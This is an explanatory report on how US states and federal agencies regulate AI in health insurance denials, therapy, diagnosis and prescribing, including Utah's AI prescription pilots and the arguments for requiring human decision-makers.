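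UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose each year as the company introduced automated processes, according to Axios (2024). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited a Senate staff finding that the denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

The timing suggests that nH Predict may have contributed to the increase in denials. But NaviHealth, which supplied the software, took over some of the insurer's post-acute reviews in the same month that the insurer started using it, so new reviewers or stricter instructions could also explain the increase. A high denial rate also does not prove that the denials were wrong, because post-acute care is expensive and clinicians can reasonably disagree about whether a patient needs a nursing facility or could recover at home.

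Senators Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat behind the report, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, later wrote to all three insurers about two inspector general reports with similar findings, according to Blumenthal's office.

In a 2024 AMA survey, 61 percent of physicians were concerned that health plans' use of AI was increasing denials, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The survey did not measure whether denials had increased. Doctors' groups have pressed for legislation. The AMA told the National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers, that it supported limits on AI in claims decisions, while industry representatives called a model law premature.

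### The laws since 2025

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars health insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the specific clinical issues may make the final decision. The software must account for each patient's clinical circumstances and be fair to patients. Insurers must review it periodically and let the state inspect it.

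Other states soon adopted parts of this approach. By August 2025, state legislators had introduced more than 250 bills on AI in health care that year. Four states had enacted laws on its use by health plans, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more laws.

| State | Bill | Timing | Main limit |
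|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1120 | Effective January 2025 | AI may not be the sole means of denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Arizona | HB 2175 | Enacted 2025 | A medical director must review each denial using independent medical judgment |
| Maryland | HB 820 | Enacted 2025 | AI must use the patient's own history and may not replace a clinician's judgment |
| Nebraska | LB 77 | Enacted 2025 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care |
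| Texas | SB 815 | Enacted 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, "wholly or partly" |
| Washington | SB 5395 | Effective June 11, 2026 | Only a licensed clinician may deny, and not by relying solely on AI |
| Iowa | HF 2635 | Effective July 1, 2026 | AI may do the initial review but may not be the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade |
| Alabama | SB 63 | Effective October 1, 2026 | AI may not decide alone, and the decision must reflect the patient's circumstances |
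| Colorado | HB 1139 | Effective January 1, 2027 | A qualified professional must review a denial that rests on AI output |
| Georgia | SB 444 | Effective January 1, 2027 | A clinical peer must take part before AI issues a denial, and AI may not override that peer |
| Utah | SB 319 | Effective January 1, 2027 | The reviewer must use independent medical judgment |
| Illinois | SB 3114 | Effective January 1, 2028 | A person must make or review each decision to pay a claim at a lower-priced code |

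A separate Illinois law on denials requires a "clinical peer" to make any adverse determination and forbids relying solely on an automated process, according to KFF.

Disclosure rules also vary. Maryland requires quarterly reports on whether AI played a part in adverse decisions. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) says Washington insurers must report each year the percentage of their prior authorization denials that were made with the help of AI. Those reports could show how common such denials are. To learn how often they were wrong, the state would also have to look at appeal results and review a sample of the denials that nobody appealed. Utah insurers must describe their use of AI on their websites, while Georgia's law does not explicitly require insurers to tell patients or doctors about it.

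Several other bills failed or stalled. The Louisiana Senate withdrew SB 246 on May 28, 2026, and a New Hampshire bill died. Pennsylvania's HB 1925 was still tabled as of May 2026. Oklahoma's HB 3675 has probably lapsed because the state's regular session ends in May, although the National Law Review still listed the bill as pending in July.

Minnesota's bill got further, passing both chambers by wide margins and reaching Governor Tim Walz on May 20, according to Pimplaskar's *Minnesota Moves to Ban AI Decision-Making in Health Insurance Authorizations*. The bill would require a licensed physician to review every denial of prior authorization. Neither Becker's list nor the July roundup includes it among the new laws, so its outcome is unclear.

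Florida's HB 527, which failed in 2026, would have required that a qualified person make any decision to deny an insurance claim. The bill covered other types of insurance as well as health insurance.

### One denial under three wordings

Suppose the software used by Kolb's health plan finds no record of physical therapy and recommends denying her MRI. A physician at the plan looks at the file for thirty seconds and agrees. Whether the denial is lawful may depend on the exact wording of the rules in the state that regulates her plan.

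Nebraska and Iowa have sole-basis rules, which forbid denials based on AI output alone but let AI contribute to them. Kolb's denial would probably be lawful there, because the plan could cite the physician's agreement as a second basis. Kolb could argue that the recommendation was the only real basis because the physician added nothing, but she would need evidence of what the physician did in those thirty seconds. Iowa also requires a qualified reviewer or clinical peer to make the denial, so the physician's credentials would matter there.

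Texas law, as the American Medical Association quotes it, forbids an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". Kolb's denial would be much harder to defend there. The software proposed the denial and supplied the reason, so it arguably made part of the decision. The plan could reply that the software only advised and the physician alone "made" the determination. But the law allows AI for administrative support and fraud detection, and a recommendation to refuse a scan does not fit easily into either category. A cautious insurer in Texas might let the software organize Kolb's records but not suggest an answer. Pimplaskar describes the Texas law as a ban on decisions based "solely" on AI, which would make it much like Nebraska's, but the quoted wording also covers decisions made partly by AI.

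Arizona and Utah require the reviewer to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Arizona's final wording covers recommendations from a junior employee as well as from a computer, because legislators dropped the earlier drafts' focus on AI. The denial would be lawful if the physician read Kolb's records and reached her own conclusion, but not if she only read the recommendation and agreed. Thirty seconds might be enough to confirm that a short file contains no physical therapy record, but would look suspicious for a complicated case. The plan's software logs could show which documents she opened but not how carefully she considered them.

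Washington gives an investigator more to check because it requires reviewers to consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. If the logs showed that Kolb's reviewer never opened her doctor's request, the plan would have trouble proving that the reviewer had considered the doctor's recommendation.

Several states also regulate what information the software uses. Colorado and Washington do not let it rely solely on group data when judging medical necessity. Kolb's denial would probably satisfy that requirement, because the software searched her own chart. It is less clear whether a program like nH Predict would, because it bases its forecasts on other patients' experience. An insurer could argue that such a forecast is individual enough, because the program selects those patients using the individual's age, diagnosis and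 physical function.

Maryland's rule may be stricter. The American Medical Association summarizes it as requiring determinations based on the patient's history "and not on group datasets". Read literally, that could exclude almost any predictive model, since such models learn from group data. The Kansas Legislative Research Department describes a weaker duty to include the patient's history and circumstances, which most models could meet.

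### Automated approvals and lower payments

Most of these laws do not restrict approvals by software. If Kolb's records had included physical therapy, her plan could generally have let software approve the scan without human review.

Legislators had good reasons to treat approvals differently from denials. A wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval usually means that the plan pays for care a doctor has already recommended. The plan also has a financial reason to catch excessive approvals, but less reason to look for wrongful denials, because it saves money on those that nobody appeals. Requiring a physician to sign every approval would mostly delay requests on which the plan and the doctor agree. Automatic approvals can still cause harm, since an unnecessary scan may lead to unnecessary surgery, and members pay for both through their premiums.

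Rules that bar insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial may change little at many insurers, since far more of them told the NAIC that they use AI to approve requests than to deny them. But the NAIC survey relies on companies' own descriptions, and an insurer whose software recommends denials for a physician to sign may not have reported using AI to deny requests.

Illinois's SB 3114 applies to payment after treatment. It targets downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim at a lower-priced code than the one the doctor submitted. For example, Kolb's doctor might bill a hypothetical $180 for a long visit and receive $120 because software reclassified it as a shorter one. Kolb has already had her appointment, so the doctor bears the immediate loss.

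Under the law, software may flag a claim, but a person must make or review every downcoding decision using the AMA's current coding guidelines. Insurers may not downcode a claim solely because of the patient's diagnosis or target clinicians who treat complex or chronic patients, according to Becker's. The law excludes self-insured employer plans and workers' compensation. An insurer could still automate most of the work, because the person may simply review the software's decision. An employee's quick approval might satisfy the law if the employee checked the claim against the guidelines.

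### Connecticut's state employee plans and Medicare

Connecticut has started with health plans for public employees. In September 2026, Comptroller Sean Scanlon announced rules for insurers' use of AI in the State Employee Health Plan and the Partnership Plan, which covers municipal workers. The two plans have more than 270,000 members (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*).

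The state has unusual leverage over these plans because it chooses the companies that run them. In February it reappointed Anthem to process medical claims and returned utilization management to the company, as Scanlon's office reported in *Comptroller Sean Scanlon, Anthem, and Quantum Health Announce Continued Partnership* (2026). If Anthem used AI in ways the state disliked, officials could renegotiate or eventually hire another company. Comptroller Scanlon wants legislators to enact similar rules for every state-regulated health plan (Golvala, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*, 2026).

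Medicare patients depend mainly on federal rules, so the new state laws would probably have done little for Lokken. The federal requirement for professional review of Medicare Advantage denials took effect in January 2024. That November, federal officials proposed requiring plans to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system made the decision, but they left this requirement out of the final rule in April 2025.

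Traditional Medicare is moving toward more automated review with a six-state prior authorization pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction (WISeR) Model. In 2023, traditional Medicare handled fewer than 400,000 prior authorization requests, or about one for every hundred beneficiaries, according to Potter. Medicare Advantage plans handled nearly two per member. Prior authorization may therefore be new to many patients in the pilot. If they get less care or wait longer for it, researchers will have to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of requiring approval at all.

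## State rules on AI that diagnoses or treats patients

State licensing laws govern who may diagnose and treat Kolb, while laws on coverage decisions govern what her health plan will pay for. Licensing laws limited AI long before legislators wrote bills about it. Since 2024, several states have added bans on AI therapy and requirements to review AI's work or tell patients about it. Utah has instead waived some of its rules so that AI can prescribe.

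### Licensing law

Every state forbids people to practice medicine without a license, and state laws generally define that practice to include diagnosing disease and prescribing drugs. Similar laws cover nursing, psychology and counseling. In Nevada, for example, psychologists, social workers and marriage therapists need a license, according to the digest in the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025).

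The radiologist who reported on Kolb's MRI was practicing medicine, and the program that marked her vertebra was a tool. If the imaging center dismissed the radiologist and sent Kolb the program's report directly, it would be unclear who had diagnosed her. The developer would never have seen her, the center would only have run the software, and a state cannot license or prosecute a program. A prosecutor could accuse either company of practicing medicine without a license, but legislators had people posing as doctors in mind when they wrote the laws against it.

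In April 2026, Delaware's House Bill 191 barred any nonhuman entity, including an AI agent, from becoming a licensed physician, physician assistant or nurse (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). An AI probably could not get a license in other states either, since licensing laws are written for applicants who went to school.

A company can usually avoid the problem by having a licensed clinician sign off on what its software produces. Some state boards have described what they expect from that clinician. North Carolina's medical board expects doctors to be able to justify their decision whether they follow an AI recommendation or depart from it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker*. New Mexico's board lets AI assist a doctor's reasoning but not replace it. These policies give a board grounds to discipline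 a careless doctor, but they do not apply to a software company that serves patients without a doctor.

Eye care laws are more specific. Laws in Kentucky (2018), Rhode Island (2022) and Georgia (2023) let eye doctors use automated tests, including AI, to prescribe glasses or contact lenses. The test cannot be the sole basis for a prescription, and it cannot by itself generate a patient's first prescription or the first renewal. The patient must also have had a traditional eye exam within the past two years.

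### Bans on AI therapy

State legislators have been strictest about AI in mental health care. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it.

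The act bars professionals from using AI to detect emotions or mental states, so a therapist could not use software that analyzes a client's voice for signs of depression, even if she checked every result. Both chambers passed the act unanimously, according to IDFPR (2025), the state's licensing department. The department can investigate violations and impose fines of up to $10,000 for each.

Nevada's law, which took full effect in July 2025, is aimed more directly at software companies. A company may not offer Nevadans an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. It also may not claim that its system can provide such care or call the system a therapist. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. Licensed providers may use AI for administrative work, such as billing and organizing session notes, but risk professional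 discipline if they use it beyond that. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of counselors, psychologists or social workers.

It is less clear how either law applies when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about panic attacks. In Nevada, the developer could argue that it did not specifically program the system for therapy. Both states also exempt self-help products that do not claim to offer professional care, so a company might drop the word "therapist" and market a nearly identical product as wellness coaching. An Illinois investigator could reply that the act covers services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health, whatever the company calls them.

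Maine and Colorado followed in 2026. Colorado's law, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) summarizes, took effect on August 12.

| State | AI conversations with clients | AI-drafted treatment plans | AI and session records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Prohibited if therapeutic | Allowed if the professional approves them | Recording requires written notice and consent |
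| Nevada | Prohibited as part of care | Probably prohibited | AI may organize notes, and the provider must check their accuracy |
| Maine | Prohibited if therapeutic | Allowed if the professional approves them | Recording requires written consent, and a professional may not turn away a client solely for refusing |
| Colorado | Allowed only if the professional takes part in real time | Allowed if the professional approves them | Recording requires written consent |

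Suppose back pain has left Kolb anxious, and her therapist wants a chatbot to coach her between sessions. This coaching would probably be illegal in Illinois, Nevada and Maine. In Colorado, the chatbot could not treat Kolb while the therapist was away, but the therapist could recommend a meditation or journaling app. The app could not diagnose or treat mental disorders and would have to disclose clearly that it is no substitute for clinical care.

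If Kolb finds a chatbot by herself, Colorado's rules for therapists do not apply. The company still may not represent that its AI provides psychotherapy, or that her conversations are confidential in the way that sessions with a therapist are. Doing either is a deceptive trade practice. During debate on the bill, Senator Kyle Mullica stressed that patients can hold a licensed professional accountable, according to News From The States.

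Nevada's restrictions explicitly cover psychiatrists, but Illinois leaves physicians out of its definition of licensed professionals, and the American Medical Association reads the Illinois act as not applying to them. An Illinois psychiatrist may therefore have more freedom to use AI than a psychologist in the same office.

From January 1, 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* will also bar health insurers, Medicaid, and the state's children's health plan from paying for psychotherapy that an AI system conducts directly with a patient. Patients can still pay for a chatbot themselves, but insurers cannot cut costs by offering one as covered therapy.

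### Clinician review

Outside mental health, states are more willing to let clinicians use AI for diagnosis if the clinicians take responsibility for it. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in effect since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment. They must act within the scope of their license, obey other restrictions on AI, tell patients they use it, and review all records created with it according to Texas Medical Board standards.

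The review duty applies only to records, so a radiologist could review the draft report on Kolb's scan without examining every image again. The conditions listed by the American Medical Association do not set a minimum review time or require her to look at the scan before she sees the program's marking. The medical board's standards could be stricter.

Texas is stricter with health plans, which may not use automated systems to make a denial, even in part. A doctor there can therefore act on an AI recommendation more freely than a plan's reviewer can. This makes some sense, because a plan saves money by withholding care and the treating doctor usually does not.

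Under a condition set in 2022, Kentucky's Medicaid program pays for care by message, in place of a meeting, only if the provider responds to the patient personally. Reviewing the patient's conversation with an AI program is not enough. New Mexico's rules for counselors, adopted in November 2025, are looser than other states' bans on AI therapy. They let counselors use AI for diagnosis and treatment planning if they oversee it and obtain informed consent. Clients can opt out without receiving worse care.

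### Disclosure and professional titles

California's AB 3030, enacted in 2024, requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in messages about clinical care. This requirement doesn't apply if a provider reads and reviews the message. A clinic that sends a patient an AI-written explanation of her MRI can either label it or have a nurse review it first. Many clinics will probably choose the label, because a standard notice costs almost nothing.

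A Texas law in effect since January 2026 covers AI in health services more broadly. Patients must receive the notice before or during the interaction, except in emergencies. Utah requires notice mainly when generative AI handles sensitive information or gives personal advice that someone might rely on, such as medical advice. Starting in January 2027, Arizona will require behavioral health professionals' consent documents to describe any use of AI, according to Silverboard and colleagues.

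These notices are most useful to patients who have an alternative. Kolb might ask to speak to a nurse, but someone with only one clinic nearby may have little choice. Neither would learn from the notice how often the software is wrong.

Other laws restrict how companies describe their software. California's AB 489, enacted in October 2025, bars AI developers from implying that a licensed professional provides their product's health advice, for example by putting "MD" after the product's name. Oregon reserves nursing titles for people, and Delaware does the same for "Doctor", "Physician" and several other titles. Tennessee bars companies from advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional and sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. Restricting titles may keep some patients from mistaking a chatbot for a doctor, but a chatbot with an ordinary brand name could give the same advice.

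Utah allows mental health chatbots that Nevada would probably ban, but a 2025 law requires suppliers to tell users that the chatbot is AI and bars them from selling users' identifiable health information. Utah has since allowed AI a much larger role in prescriptions.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In 2024, Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state requirements so that a company can test a product under supervision. This kind of program is called a regulatory sandbox. The waivers can last one to three years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Delaware and Texas are setting up similar programs.

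The health technology company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in the sandbox in January 2026. A patient confirms that she lives in Utah, picks her medicine from a list, answers a few questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The list has 192 medicines, including drugs for asthma, anxiety and depression, according to the National Law Review.

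The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

If Kolb took a drug for high blood pressure, the AI would have to ask about side effects and allergies, and check whether the drug interacted with her other medicines and was still working. It would have to send her to a physician if her answers conflicted or her case was complicated, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Kolb or her pharmacist could also ask for a physician at any time.

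The second pilot, which began in October 2026, lets AI write a patient's first prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI treats acne starting at $4.99 a month. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A renewal builds on a clinician's earlier diagnosis, but Nolla's AI has to determine whether the patient has acne. The eye care laws in Kentucky, Rhode Island and Georgia would not let software do the equivalent for glasses. However, the wrong acne cream is usually less dangerous than the wrong blood pressure drug.

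In both pilots, physicians do less as the number of cases grows.

| Physician's role | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every prescription before it goes out | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every prescription afterward | Next 1,000 requests in the group | Up to the 500th patient |
| Checks a sample | Later requests | Weekly, after the 500th patient |

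According to the state, Doctronic's physicians move from one stage to the next only if the AI has proved safe. But even if physicians found no serious errors among Nolla's first 500 patients, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 1 in 167, by the statisticians' rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from selling user data or disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Injured patients can still seek compensation, but the state's licensing division gives up some of its power to act against the company. The agreement lasts twelve months and is not a state endorsement.

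It is unclear who would be liable if an AI prescription renewal injured a patient. A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for the consequences. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether a company like Doctronic would have the same responsibility, mostly because the question has not been brought to them. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

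### Results and objections

About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with reviewing physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the system's safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, though it had heard anecdotally that patients could get help in several languages and at any hour.

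The first detailed results, published in May, showed that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician, according to TechTarget. Physicians usually agreed with its recommendations, but the sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. The state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare.

Later figures suggest that the AI handled fewer requests than those results implied. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter, according to state data that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarized. The two sets of figures may not count the same things. For example, a patient who gives up halfway through the questions has made a request, but the AI may never have made a recommendation. Doctronic reports 97 percent agreement with doctors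 and no adverse events.

Because volume has been low, the pilot has also produced little evidence about AI working without a physician reviewing each case. A group of medicines needs 1,250 requests to reach the sampling stage, so at most one group could have reached it by the end of September. Doctronic's agreement runs for twelve months from signing, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), so the state will soon have to decide whether to extend it.

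In an April letter signed by eleven of its fourteen members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that a licensed practitioner must reassess the patient for each refill, because someone who keeps renewing a drug without an assessment may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

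State officials refused the next day. They said that physicians were still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They also noted that the board's role was advisory and invited it to examine the pilot's data. The reply was reasonable for the first phase but did not fully address the board's main concern, which was what would happen once physicians stopped approving each renewal.

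The American College of Physicians (ACP), a national organization of internal medicine doctors, objected to the later phases too. The ACP argued that a high rate of agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use independently. A physician who sees only the patient's answers to the AI could miss the same problem the AI missed. If Kolb forgot to mention a recent kidney test, the AI and the physician might both approve a drug that her regular doctor would have stopped.

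Access to Kolb's medical record might prevent that mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make such access a condition of the pilot, and compared its advantages with the information that clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. The board described how doctors should handle refills, but if many clinics in practice renew drugs after a brief look at the chart, Doctronic's questions might be more thorough than the care they replace.

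Utah also has a way to make successful experiments permanent. Since May 2026, its Office of Professional Licensure Review has been able to evaluate whether health professionals' scope of practice should include AI and other innovations. It must consider evidence on safety, effectiveness and cost before recommending a change, according to Holland & Knight.

### The FDA and federal law

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The renewal pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA not intervening, and the agency could change its position.

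The FDA's authority over medical devices extends to software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
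3. It supports or advises a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The program that marked Kolb's vertebra fails the first condition because it analyzes an image. A program that read her chart, suggested physical therapy and showed her doctor the relevant guideline might qualify. If the same program advised Kolb directly, it would fail the third condition.

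The fourth condition is the hardest to apply to generative AI. A chatbot can give a doctor a plausible explanation and real references even if neither reflects how it produced the answer. The doctor may still be able to check whether the references support the recommendation, but that takes time and expertise.

The FDA can also authorize a device to work without a clinician interpreting its results. It did so in 2018 for IDx-DR, a program that detects an eye disease caused by diabetes from photographs of the retina. FDA authorization does not give the software a medical license, so a state could still require a clinician to order the test or review the result.

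In August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI. The agency would base its scrutiny on how autonomous a tool is and how much harm its errors could cause, and would pay most attention to tools that take clinical action, according to *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026). Under this approach, an AI that sends a prescription to a pharmacy would presumably face more scrutiny than one that drafts a prescription for a doctor. Randi Seigel, a partner at the law firm Manatt, Phelps & Phillips, believes the agency's recent actions indicate that it may eventually weigh in more heavily on generative AI in medical devices. The discussion paper is not a rule, and Horowitz thinks it is too early to know what rules will follow.

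A federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, having introduced a similar one in 2023. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had not become law by July 2026, when the Associated Press reported that federal law still did not allow AI prescribing. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

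## The case for requiring a human to decide

People who want a human to make these decisions often disagree on other issues. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told legislators in January 2026 that new technology should develop in ways that are "moral and ethical", and proposed limiting AI in insurance claims. In Rhode Island, a bill sponsored by Democratic state senator Linda Ujifusa to restrict AI in coverage denials passed one chamber in 2025. A North Carolina bill against coverage decisions based solely on AI drew interest from Republicans, according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*.

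The AMA and patient groups also support limits, as do the NAIC Consumer Representatives, advocates who represent the public at NAIC meetings but do not work for the organization. They commissioned *Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance* (2024), which combines a literature review with interviews of seven organizations, including a health plan, a physicians' trade group and a state insurance department.

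Most of these supporters accept AI as a tool. The AMA says its chief executive, John Whyte, wants AI to enhance physicians' work without replacing them. The consumer representatives see a use for software that speeds up approvals, but they want a clinically trained person to be accountable for every denial.

### Individual judgment

Whether care is medically necessary depends on the patient. Software usually assesses a request using written criteria or what happened to similar patients, but a particular patient may be an exception. Supporters of human review therefore want a person to consider the patient's circumstances before a health plan refuses care.

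Suppose Kolb's doctor didn't prescribe physical therapy because he suspected a spinal fracture, which exercise could make worse. Software that only checks for a therapy record would deny her MRI, but a physician who read the doctor's note would probably approve it. Many physicians fear that insurers' AI will "override good medical judgment", according to the AMA's *Physicians concerned AI increases prior authorization denials*.

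However, the plan's physician also works from written criteria and has never examined Kolb. A good model might read her whole chart while a rushed physician reads one page. An argument based only on accuracy weakens as the software improves.

A patient might want a person to consider her case even if software made fewer mistakes, much as a defendant might want a human judge. This preference does not depend on accuracy, so evidence about error rates cannot refute it. But a physician who approves a denial after thirty seconds has not given her case the consideration she wants.

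The argument is much weaker for insurance prices, because the law expects insurers to charge identical customers the same amount.

### Accountability

The threat of suspension or a lawsuit gives Kolb's radiologist a reason to be careful, and Kolb has someone to hold responsible if the radiologist misreads her scan. Software has no license to suspend, and the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* reports a new policy that AI should not be able to get one.

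In health coverage, the consumer representatives worry that proprietary AI can hide who is responsible for a harmful denial. A plan might blame the vendor's model, and the vendor might blame the plan's settings. The physicians' trade group interviewed for their report wanted people to be able to "trace a decision back to a specific actor".

The insurer is already responsible, though. North Dakota's insurance commissioner, Jon Godfread, said ultimate responsibility for a decision lies with the company and its board, according to Nibbelin. Supporters of human review could reply that a large company may treat a penalty as a cost of doing business. A New Jersey bill would prohibit insurers from letting AI make the final decision to deny a home, auto or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*). That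 penalty may do little to deter an insurer facing a $40,000 flood claim, whereas a physician who could lose her license has more at stake.

Doctors may be weakening this argument. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that doctors want protection when AI gets something wrong. A narrow shield could be fair, for example if a doctor reasonably relied on a device with a defect she could not have detected, and the patient could sue the manufacturer instead. But a broad shield could leave the patient with nobody to sue, even though a human made the decision. The AMA has called for "clear accountability" in its proposals on clinical AI liability.

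### Repeated errors

A model's mistake can affect every request an insurer receives, while a human reviewer's mistake affects only the requests she handles. Suppose a health plan's software misreads a form and, as a result, wrongly denies 1 percent of 200,000 requests a year, or 2,000 requests. A physician who misread the same form and handled 4,000 requests would wrongly deny 40 at the same rate, and her colleagues might read the form correctly.

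Some models can also learn from their reviewers' mistakes. The consumer representatives describe a program that approves, denies or escalates requests and uses nurses' decisions on the escalated cases to adjust its criteria. The program starts approving requests for a treatment without escalating them if nurses approve nearly all of them, but it could also learn to refuse a treatment that nurses wrongly refuse. A health plan executive told the researchers that the company avoids this by "freezing" each model for one to two years and retraining it separately before using it on patients.

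A final human check can catch some of these errors. Nibbelin cites a rental car business that billed customers thousands of dollars because of software glitches. An employee who looked at such a bill would probably have noticed the mistake.

Other errors are hard to see in a single case. For decades, doctors estimated kidney function with a standard formula that included the patient's race, which could make a Black patient's kidneys appear healthier than they were. Doctors largely abandoned the formula only in 2021, after researchers questioned its validity and its effects on Black patients. Human review therefore works better against errors that look odd in one file than against errors that show up only across thousands.

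### Insurers' incentives

A health plan saves money when it wrongly denies care and nobody appeals. If a physician has to study each request, the plan must pay for her time. Suppose fifteen minutes of it costs $50. Having her refuse a $30 blood test would make little financial sense, but software that costs ten cents per request could refuse thousands of them profitably. Requiring a human to decide would reduce the plan's financial incentive to deny inexpensive care.

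Only 20 percent of physicians always appeal an adverse decision, according to the AMA's *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials*. When physicians explained why they did not appeal, 67 percent said they doubted they would win and 55 percent said they lacked the staff or other resources.

Critics also suspect that insurers build their financial interest into the software. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, a review of an article by law professor Jennifer Oliva, describes coverage algorithms as trained on data "optimized for cost containment". The consumer representatives cite *Wit v. United Behavioral Health*, a case about mental health coverage, as evidence that a UnitedHealth subsidiary put its finances ahead of accepted standards of care. They credit that finding to a federal appeals court, but it came from the trial court, and the appeals court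 later reversed part of the judgment. The case concerned written guidelines, which can favor the insurer whether a person or a program applies them.

Insurers say they do not use AI this way. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told a House committee in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News. The consumer representatives had cited a ProPublica investigation of Cigna when they warned that algorithms could quickly make thousands of unwarranted denials. But ProPublica's headline described doctors rejecting claims without reading them, and Cigna says AI does not power its process. If so, the case is better evidence that automation can let insurers deny claims with little effort even when a physician signs the denials.

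The incentive argument therefore supports requiring that reviewers have time and independence, because a signature alone would do little. The consumer representatives want plans to stop paying reviewers solely by the number of claims they process and to protect reviewers who overrule the software. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen requires a human to sign off but does not specify what that means.

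Physicians doubt that insurers will fix this voluntarily. Insurers had pledged that appropriately qualified clinicians would review denials based on medical necessity, but only 24 percent of the 1,000 physicians in a 2025 AMA survey said this consistently happened. Physicians may not always know who reviewed a request, and many have a financial interest because they earn money from the care that plans refuse.

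### Contestability

To appeal effectively, Kolb needs to know why the plan refused her scan. If she learns that the plan found no record of physical therapy, her doctor can send one. A low score from a model, with no other explanation, gives her little to respond to, and the vendor may treat the model's data and criteria as trade secrets.

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly and a computer scientist, told KFF Health News that many people already find insurers' answers "inscrutable". He doubted that a layer of AI whose decisions cannot be explained would help. A consumer advocate interviewed for the consumer representatives' report said that before AI, patients could at least sometimes get a clear reason for a denial. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026), a proposal on AI in Medicaid, says that patients, clinicians and regulators often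 cannot tell whether meaningful human oversight took place.

Human decisions can be just as opaque. According to Monahan, patients decades ago felt similar anger at the "faceless bureaucrats" who overruled their doctors. Kolb learns less from a physician's note that says "not medically necessary" than from a simple program's report that a therapy record is missing. Even a detailed explanation may leave out the real reason for a decision, such as the reviewer's wish to clear a backlog.

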